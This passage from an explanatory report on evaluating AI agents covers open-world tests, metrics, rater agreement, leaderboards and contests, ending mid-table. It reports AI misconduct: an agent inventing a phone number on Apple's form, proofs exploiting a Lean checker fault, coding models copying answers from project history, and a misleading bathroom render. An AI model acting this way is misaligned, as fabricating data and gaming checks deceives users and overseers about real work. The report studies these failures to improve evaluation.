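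Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to judge whether a test is open-world: whether it involves live services or users, whether the task would take a person days or weeks, how few tasks there are, whether people may step in when an incidental obstacle blocks the agent, and whether the assessment rests mainly on close reading of the logs. No single dimension is decisive. For example, they classify as open-world an experiment in which an AI model played Pokémon, even though it ran in a sealed environment.

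The first two dimensions describe the domain, and the other three describe how the evaluator runs the test, so the same domain can appear at several levels. For example, experts judge the work in GDPval, which puts it close to an open-world evaluation. A popular variant replaces the experts with a language model, which makes it much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

### The CRUX project and the iPhone app

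Kapoor and colleagues also started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The team deliberately kept the coding easy because it wanted to know whether an agent could handle the other steps, including security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's forms and a review that the agent could not control.

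The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and work for days at a time. It had its own Mac environment and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of the team's time and $50 in model fees. After two practice runs that stopped before submission, the team told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

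The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991 in model fees, of which only $25 was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was for checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to smaller helper agents and keep shorter notes, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

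People intervened five times. Four interventions came from Apple's rules or technical trouble: Apple blocks software from approving its security prompts, the team had to authorise the final release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details the team had already given it. It asked for help, and after a team member suggested reusing those details, it found a stored access key and continued.

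According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting faults. Apple's reviewers still approved it without objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would have handled a rejection.

The run is good evidence that an agent could nearly complete this process by itself, but weak evidence that it is good at making apps people would want. The team warned Apple about possible mass submissions four weeks before publishing. The success criterion, publication, came from outside the team and was unambiguous, but the agent met it despite a broken switch and a false phone number.

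### Whether a precise task can always be optimised for

Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task specified precisely enough to be a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. In reinforcement learning, developers need a reward that a computer can calculate thousands of times, and an automatically scored benchmark provides one. Some testing platforms are already used for training as well. A system trained this way can become skilled at the benchmark without gaining broader ability, as Chollet warned.

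*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the second CRUX experiment. The team took one question from each of two AI research papers that were not yet public and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write a paper on it. The agents managed all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

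This fits the argument, because engineering gives quick signals of success that open-ended research lacks. But research is also harder, longer and more original than publishing a simple app, and two papers cannot show which difference mattered. In a further run, another company's model failed in similar ways on one of the two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also says that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and that this could have affected the design and the interpretation.

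The argument seems right about what developers can do but less convincing about the consequences. Optimising for chess results produced programs that are good at chess, because winning games is all that people mean by chess ability. Optimising for a score becomes a problem when the score is only a proxy for what people want. For example, a software project's maintainers may reject code that passes its tests.

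Precise scoring doesn't make optimisation easy either. Pitfall has an exact score, yet the learning programs described earlier failed to do well at it. CEO-Bench scores only the cash left at the end, yet most of the models in The Decoder's report went bankrupt, and a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. The effects of a bad decision there may take weeks of simulated time to appear. Newer models may well do better, since developers can rerun a simulation as often as they like, but those models would have to learn to price, plan and negotiate under uncertainty, at least as the simulation represents these things. Real complexity therefore gives a benchmark some protection, because a system has to learn more to score well.

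Vague tasks may also become easier to train on. If an AI reviewer could reliably judge research papers, developers could train on its verdicts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft in the second CRUX experiment, but that doesn't show it was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### What open-world tests cost

An evaluator who moves towards the open-world end gives up much of what makes benchmarks useful. The iPhone experiment was one run, and an agent that succeeds only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt. A single success therefore shows that something is possible but gives very little evidence of how often it would happen. Kapoor and colleagues accept this. They want to find the upper limit of what agents can do, as an early warning, and they say that open-world tests cannot cleanly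 rank models because the variation between one agent's runs may be larger than the difference between two agents.

Repeating the test elsewhere is difficult too. Apple can change its review process, and later agents can look up worked examples that have since appeared online. Different teams also make different decisions about when to help. Kapoor and colleagues themselves note that calling the OpenClaw crash a technical fault was a judgement. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check such decisions, but the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and both people and software can miss things in them.

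Without a clear claim, these tests also lead to arguments that nobody can settle. An Anthropic researcher had a team of AI agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that it fell well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The write-up had not made clear which comparison it was meant to support.

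Benchmarks are no longer as clearly cheaper than open-world tests as they once were. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing some agents on a single security benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars per agent. Expert time is still a larger obstacle for open-world tests, because someone who knows the field has to spend days on each result.

Most claims about general ability will have to rest mainly on benchmarks in complex domains, because such claims require tests in many domains and some estimate of reliability. A few open-world runs are most useful before the evaluator builds those benchmarks. For example, someone designing a test of app development could learn from the iPhone run to include misplaced login details, a form that requires information the agent doesn't have, and a ten-day wait.

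## Choosing a measure of progress

In the iPhone experiment, Apple's approval decided whether the agent had succeeded, and Apple approved an app with a sound switch that did nothing. Realistic obstacles don't help much if the success criterion misses such faults. Evaluators therefore have to choose the metric as carefully as the domain, because the same performance can score well on one metric and poorly on another.

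### What to look for in a metric

To be useful for tracking progress, a metric must be objective, meaning that different judges would score the same performance alike, and it must have three other properties.

The numbers on the scale should have a clear meaning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the standard distinction from measurement theory between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as when a judge rates essays from 1 to 5. Averaging those ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may be untested. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so averages make sense. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another, as with hours or dollars.

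A measure of progress should show gains before a system can complete whole tasks. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Counting only finished tasks makes this gradual improvement look like a sudden leap. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this explains some of the abrupt jumps that researchers have reported in language models, but others also appear in continuous measures.

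A measure should also allow scores above the human level. Hendrycks and Woodside, in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, recommend a clear floor and ceiling, and think it helps if a system can do better than experts. They also want enough test items to detect an improvement of one percentage point, which usually means a few thousand.

Few tests of long, realistic work come close to that number. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 real freelance projects, each with a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. Their main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the original paper scored 2.5% and the next two each scored 2.1%, a difference of one project.

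### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest check on objectivity is to have two people score the same work and count how often they agree. But two people who guess will also agree some of the time, and more often if one answer is much more common. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of two observers who each rate 80% of cases "appropriate". If they chose those cases at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

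Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the version given in Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix B (Cohen's Kappa)*,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when observers agree completely and 0 or less when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If chance agreement is 68%, two observers who agree on 82.5% of cases have a kappa of only 0.45.

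The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) shows why it matters to correct for chance agreement. It reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI's work was acceptable, but nearly all of the work was unacceptable. If each evaluator accepted 5% of the work, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa about 0.41. If each accepted 2.5%, chance agreement would be 95.1%, which is higher than the observed rate. The evaluators may well have been careful, but the 94.4% figure is not good evidence of that. When they compared two AI systems' work instead, with a tie as the third option, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.36, so the two figures may reflect similar levels of agreement beyond chance.

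The right statistic for measuring agreement between raters depends on how the scoring is set up. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains that Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who both score every item. Fleiss' kappa suits larger panels that choose between categories, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and penalize small disagreements less than large ones. Caban suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when the score will decide whether someone deploys a system. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, and a few involved no rating of their own, so the share in the whole field could be different.

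High agreement doesn't make a score correct either. Judges can all overlook the same thing, and a computer program can give perfectly consistent scores while repeating the same mistake.

### Formal checks

A formal check is a rule that a computer applies, such as a suite of software tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It takes few resources to run and applies the same standard to every system, but it measures only whether the result meets a precise specification.

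Software tests can miss many errors. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by people for quality, scores an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) with tests that mostly came from the original project. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened those tests in *SWE-ABS* and rechecked 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. One task required converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 faulty patches passed.

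Language models wrote many of the new tests, so some of the rejections could be wrong, although Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen tests that accepted only one solution. OpenAI notes that project tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check one specific change.

Benchmarks that use proof checkers can also have faults. Lean, a widely used checker, has a small core program called the kernel that verifies every step of a proof. But the kernel verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which a person or a model had to translate from ordinary mathematics, sometimes incorrectly. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants and found 398 faults that software could confirm, some probably repeated across variants. One early translation contained contradictory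 conditions, which made the theorem trivial to prove. Translations can also go wrong because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. Such faults can raise a score, or lower it if the mistranslated theorem is impossible to prove.

Models optimised to score well on a measure exploit these gaps. A fault in older versions of Lean let a proof appear to succeed without the kernel having checked it, and at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault. Gui (2026) tested coding models in *Coding or Cheating?* and found that nearly all of them searched for an existing answer, for example in the project's history, instead of working one out. Caban cites an audit in which agents that took no action still passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

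### Natural outcomes

Some activities produce a result that nobody has to judge. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a business ends up with a certain amount of cash, and a forecast event either happens or doesn't. A formula such as the Brier score can then score the forecast. These outcomes reflect the combined effect of everything the system did, including things a checklist would have missed.

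Outcomes depend partly on luck and other people's decisions, so a single outcome is weak evidence of skill. Many also take a long time to arrive. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires waiting to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that need interaction with a client. Evaluators who want fast results will tend to drop the activities in which outcomes are the best evidence.

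When a measured outcome differs from what people intended, a system can exploit the difference, as some of the Atari programs and the iPhone agent did. A second measure without the same loophole, such as having a person open the finished app, helps guard against this.

### Rank against rivals

When no absolute standard exists, judges can often still say which of two performances is better. The Elo system, designed for chess, turns many such comparisons into ratings. As Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) set out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the predicted probability that player A beats player B is

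P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Suppose A has 1,600 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is (1,200 − 1,600) / 400 = −1, and 10^−1 is 0.1, so A's probability of winning is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. B's is about 9%, so the odds are 10 to 1.

| Rating gap | Stronger player wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
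| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. If a game can move a rating by at most 20 points, A gains 1.8 points if it wins, as expected, and drops 18.2 if it loses. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction.

Elo ratings can show progress among systems that all fail. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compared pairs of AI deliverables, and the agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509 on a scale that fixes the human professionals at 1,000. A future system could score above 1,000, so the scale can also measure progress beyond the human level. But Elo ratings rely on a model whose predictions can differ from direct measurements. The formula gives the best agent, rated 509, a 5.6% chance against the professionals, more than twice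 the 2.5% that evaluators measured directly.

The Elo formula also assumes that a single number can capture each competitor's strength. In rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another, Elo gives all three the same rating. Ratings also depend on which competitors are in the pool. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten near-copies of B in the pool, Elo rates A only 98 points above C and predicts that A will win 63% of their games.

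Developers can exploit this dependence. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. A closely related statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on a dataset of over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. About 2,000 strategic votes could lift many models by two or three places, and larger campaigns lifted some by up to 20. Votes on pairs that did not include the promoted model also helped, because they lowered its rivals' ratings. Adding copies of a model that the promoted model usually beat raised the promoted model by up to 15 places. Anonymity gave limited protection because a simple method identified the openly downloadable models with over 80% precision.

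A developer can also raise its score without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that tested several private variants and published only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. A lead that large would imply a 64% win rate, even though the real difference could be slight. Even a fair ranking can't show whether the top system is good enough to use.

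### Acceptance by a practitioner

An evaluator can instead ask someone who does that kind of work whether they would accept the result. This captures requirements that are hard to write down. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes for each project and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

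Practitioners' decisions also depend on things other than quality. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests, which are proposed software changes that a project's maintainers can merge or turn down. They found that attributes of the submitter had the most influence on whether a change was merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 79.5% of respondents would accept new tests from a human without further explanation if automatic checks had passed, but only 61.5% would accept them from an AI. Reviewers should therefore not know who did the work.

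Acceptance can also be too lenient a measure. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the AI changes studied, many of which introduced new code-quality warnings. Work can also win approval by looking better than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, which was crude. A client who looked only at the picture would probably have been pleased.

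### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study directly comparing a formal check with practitioners' judgement. It used patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The oldest model was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have since replaced. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool).

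The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had rejected good work on only one of 27 issues, so the main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and did not know who had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

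The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this strictness, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

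Adjusted for their inconsistency, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test suite's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

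The evidence on the trend is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the study does not compare the two on equal terms. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. These limits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since many of the complaints were about defects in the code. METR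 recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not abandoning them.

### What dividing by the human rate repairs

Dividing the raw acceptance rate by 68% corrects for good work that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose half of a model's patches deserve to be merged, and maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the others. The raw rate is then 34%, and dividing it by 68% gives the correct rate, 50%.

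The correction does not account for bad patches that reviewers accept. If the maintainers accept 10% of the undeserving patches, the raw rate becomes 39% and the adjusted score 57%. The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally strict with human and AI patches. If they disliked the typical style of AI code and accepted only half of the deserving AI patches, the adjusted score would be 37%. If they recognised the old human patches, the human rate would rise, which would also lower every model's score.

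The human rate of 68% is an estimate from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% of the human rate. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Dividing every model's score by the human rate also leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot fix a metric that ranks systems wrongly.

### Money earned

Money is a natural scale for paid work. It has a true zero, is easy to understand, and gives more weight to work that clients value more. The Remote Labor Index credits an agent with the price of the original human work for each project it completes. The table shows the results from the 2025 paper.

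| Agent | Automation rate | Elo | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | 1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | 858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | 1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | 1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | 520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | 210 |

Scores have since risen a great deal. The Center for AI Safety reported an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The early results still show that the ranking depends on the metric. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less. ChatGPT agent completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a higher Elo rating.

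Dollar totals depend heavily on a few expensive projects. The average price in the index is about $633, while the median is $200. Prices also reflect where and when someone did the work. An agent could maximise its earnings by concentrating on the most expensive projects. The index's dollar figure is also imputed, since no client paid the agents, and it excludes the cost of running them.

Mazeika and colleagues account for running costs with a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total bill falls if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project. Suppose a human charges $200 for one project and $1,000 for another. If an agent does the first acceptably for $20 and fails the second, the bill falls from $1,200 to $1,020, or 15%. An agent can therefore score well by doing easy work cheaply.

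Even a good measure of economic value covers only the tasks in the test. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

### Cheap checks and expert judgement

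Automatic checks are cheap and repeatable but narrow, while expert judgement covers more but is slower, costlier and less consistent. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge each project, taking 11.4 minutes each on average. For 240 projects, this takes about 137 hours for every agent tested.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that human grading is not only expensive but also suggests that nobody has worked out what good performance is. Hendrycks was later a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, which relies entirely on human graders because automatic graders could not yet do the job. The 2022 argument is reasonable for narrow skills such as recognising images, but weaker for work like designing an advertisement, where clients can recognise a good result without being able to specify it beforehand.

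Using a language model as the judge could offer both advantages, but it can accept far too much work from newer models. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work, and set its threshold to match the 3.3% human acceptance rate on four earlier systems. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center's explanation for the excess acceptances is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. For example, catching a fake bathroom render requires opening the 3D model and looking. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval also agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

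An evaluator can combine the two by running the automatic check on everything and having experts review a random sample of both passes and failures. If p is the share that passes, a the share of passes that experts accept, and b the share of failures that they accept, then

estimated acceptance rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If 60% of outputs pass the automatic check, and experts accept half of those that pass and 4% of those that fail, the estimated acceptance rate is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.316, or about 32%. The automatic check reduces the number of expert reviews needed, and the expert reviews correct its pass rate.

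The values of a and b are specific to the systems that the experts reviewed. A new model may fail in ways that the check misses more often, particularly if its developers trained it on the same kind of check. This seems to be roughly what happened with the Center's judge, so the experts need to review a new sample with each generation of models.

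## Checking that a standard really comes from outside

The Remote Labor Index takes its projects and prices from real freelance jobs, but the researchers' own evaluators judge the AI's version, and the clients who paid for those jobs never see it. Many standards that researchers call external are similar mixtures, with some parts taken from outside and others supplied by the researchers themselves.

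### Questions to ask of a borrowed standard

Five questions help to separate the borrowed parts from the rest:

1. Who made the tasks, and did the researchers select or edit them afterwards?
2. Who set the pass mark, and who decides whether a particular performance meets it?
3. What did those people want the standard for?
4. Did it exist before anyone thought of testing AI with it?
5. What evidence connects a good result with performance that matters?

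A standard can be entirely external and still be a poor measure. The driving test, for example, does well on most of these criteria but badly on evidence, since new drivers' faults had little relation to their later accidents.

If people wrote a test before anyone considered giving it to AI, they can't have biased it for or against a particular system. But an old test also gives developers years of past papers to train on.

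The answers also depend on how the evaluator uses the standard. An AI system can enter the real event and be scored by its judges. Researchers can instead replay a past event by giving the system the old tasks and comparing its score with the old results. Or they can imitate the standard by keeping the tasks and replacing the judges with a substitute, such as a hired panel or a language model. Replay and imitation are cheaper than live entry and easier to repeat, but researchers do more of the work themselves and can change the standard without noticing.

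### Live entry: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest where school students try to solve six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. About half of the contestants win a medal, and about 8% win gold. In 2025, the organisers officially coordinated with some AI developers for the first time, according to Gulf Daily News.

Google DeepMind was one of them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that their system solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. The IMO's coordinators graded the answers by the same criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed a score of 35, enough for gold.

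OpenAI also announced that it had solved five problems, but its graders were three former IMO medallists (The Express Tribune, 2025). The problems therefore came from the IMO, while the grading only imitated the IMO's. This probably mattered little here, because a complete proof is correct whoever reads it, and OpenAI published its proofs. It would matter more for incomplete proofs, because a panel hired for the occasion may not have a standard for how much credit to give a proof with a gap. A commenter in the discussion of *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* points out that coordinators need such a standard.

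*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, calls the claims of official grading misrepresentations at best, because asking a few individual coordinators is not the same as using channels that all the official personnel endorse. This seems too harsh on Google DeepMind, whose score the IMO's president publicly confirmed. But the post also says that someone outside the AI companies should set the test conditions, and nobody did that in 2025.

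Luong and Lockhart's own announcement ends with a note that the IMO checked the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not verify how much computing power the companies used, whether people helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Riehl adds that such models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate best. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by The Sizzle, also warned against simple comparisons when the competing teams choose the test method.

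These objections weaken the comparison with students more than they weaken the claim about ability. The 2025 result is strong evidence that Google DeepMind had a system that could solve five Olympiad problems in the time allowed. It is much weaker evidence that the system would have won a gold medal under the students' conditions, since no student can run many attempts in parallel.

The process had become stricter by 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had a set time to answer, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. The same article mentions an investor who gave the problems to four other AI models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.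 Those scores are plausible, but they did not come from the official process, and a reader could not tell that from the numbers alone.

### What a live event can and can't control

The organisers of a live event can close some of these gaps by writing rules for AI entrants, as the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) did for its 2026 contest. Under IOAI's *AI Models Track Rules Format* (2026), a model that the public cannot use receives a percentile score but no award. The jury marks the entries whose process it could verify, and only the organisers may state how the results compare with those of people. IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026) adds that entrants generally cannot withdraw after taking part in a session, which makes it harder to publish only good results. Sponsors may also compete, and they can enter a second system for free, while other entrants pay €25,000. This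 doesn't mean the jury is biased, but it is relevant to who runs the standard.

Contests with automatic scoring avoid most disputes about judges. In the 2025 heuristics finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest, an OpenAI system worked alone for ten hours under the same conditions as the human finalists and came second. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that another OpenAI system came first about a year later, with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

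Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats the 2025 Olympiad as a model for future tests. It recommends testing AI systems in practices where people already judge each other's work, for example by seeing whether one could win a best-paper award, publish in a law review or win a short-story contest. This approach is attractive because the judges have had decades to work out what counts as good, and no researcher has to write a marking scheme.

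But live events are rare and include few tasks, so they provide little evidence about reliability. They also take up the time of people who never agreed to evaluate AI. The *IMO 2025* post criticizes the companies' announcements for drawing press attention away from the students. A law review's editors might object more strongly to receiving a thousand articles from a benchmark.

### Replay: MLE-bench

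Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests. Each contest's organizer supplies data, such as photographs of diseased leaves, and entrants build a model that makes predictions. Kaggle scores the predictions against hidden answers, ranks the entrants on a leaderboard and awards medals to the best.

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 75 finished Kaggle contests. They started with 5,673, dropped those organised by users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. An agent gets a contest's description and data, has 24 hours to submit predictions, and receives any medal its score would have earned on the final leaderboard. The best agent in the original paper won a medal in 16.9% of contests. Later agents did much better, and *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 43.56%.

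MLE-bench does well on most of the five questions. Outsiders designed the contests, chose the metrics and set the medal rules, and they wanted good predictions rather than a test of AI agents. The evidence that medals reflect wider ability is weaker. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the contests they chose have clear instructions, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in real AI research people often have to work these out for themselves.

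Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so in those cases Chan and colleagues made their own test set by holding back part of the public training data, usually 10%. The medal thresholds still come from people's scores on the original test set, so the agent and the people it is compared with are scored on different data.

### How a rebuilt test set biases the comparison

A new test set taken from a contest's training data may be easier than the original. The original test data can differ from the training data, for example because it comes from a later month or another hospital. A slice of the training data lacks that difference, so a model trained on the rest tends to do better on it. Even a small gain can matter, because leaderboards are often crowded and a fraction of a point can move an entry hundreds of places.

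Chan and colleagues guarded against this by choosing contests whose training and test data came from the same distribution, and by checking that a sample submission scored about the same on both test sets. They expected the scores to be comparable, especially on average. But requiring the same distribution excludes contests in which conditions change between training and use, as they often do in real work.

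A smaller test set also makes results depend more on luck. Suppose a bronze medal needs 90% accuracy and an agent's true accuracy is 88%. The agent has almost no chance of reaching the threshold on 10,000 test items, but it will reach it about 12% of the time on 400. Luck can also make a strong agent miss a medal, but if most agents are below the threshold, it will add more medals than it removes.

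Other differences work against the agent. It trains on less data than the original entrants had and gets 24 hours instead of weeks or months. Kaggle's entrants could often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, while the agent learns only whether its file is valid. But it can use methods that nobody had invented when an older contest ran. The net effect isn't obvious from the design, so someone has to measure it.

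### Medals in replay and on real leaderboards

*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) reports such a measurement. Kaggle still accepts late entries to some finished contests and scores them on the original hidden data. Kulibaba and colleagues ran six combinations of agent and model once each on contests of this kind from the easier part of MLE-bench, and compared the medals from the two methods. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 15 contests, so the table also gives the number of medals.

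| Agent and model | Medals in replay | Medals on the real leaderboard | Medals in the same contest on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 20% (3) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 27% (4) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% (2) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% (2) | 7% (1) | 0% (0) |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 27% (4) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |
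| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (3) | 13% (2) | 7% (1) |

Every agent won more medals in replay, 18 in total against nine on the real leaderboards. More worrying, the last column shows that only three medals came from the same agent in the same contest under both methods, so replay awarded 15 medals that the real leaderboards did not and missed six that they did. If the rebuilt test sets were just a bit easier, replay should have reproduced nearly all the real medals and added some extras.

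These numbers are small, and with one run per agent, some of the mismatch could be chance. Kulibaba and colleagues were introducing a rival benchmark, Kompete-bench, so they had a reason to look for faults. Kompete-bench combines the 15 older contests with 11 from 2024 and 2025, all with real leaderboards. No agent won a medal on the recent contests, and their own agent, KompeteAI, beat 14% of human entrants, compared with 47.6% on the older ones. They attribute the weaker recent results partly to recent entrants having the same tools as the agents, along with outside datasets and more elaborate methods. Published solutions to the older contests may also have helped the agents.

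Replay doesn't always double an agent's medals, so halving every score would be a mistake. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *CoMind*. Their agent won medals in 36% of MLE-bench contests, and they then entered it in eight Kaggle contests that were still running. The last column of this table applies MLE-bench's medal rules to the ranks they report.

| Live contest | Rank | Teams | Medal under MLE-bench's rules |
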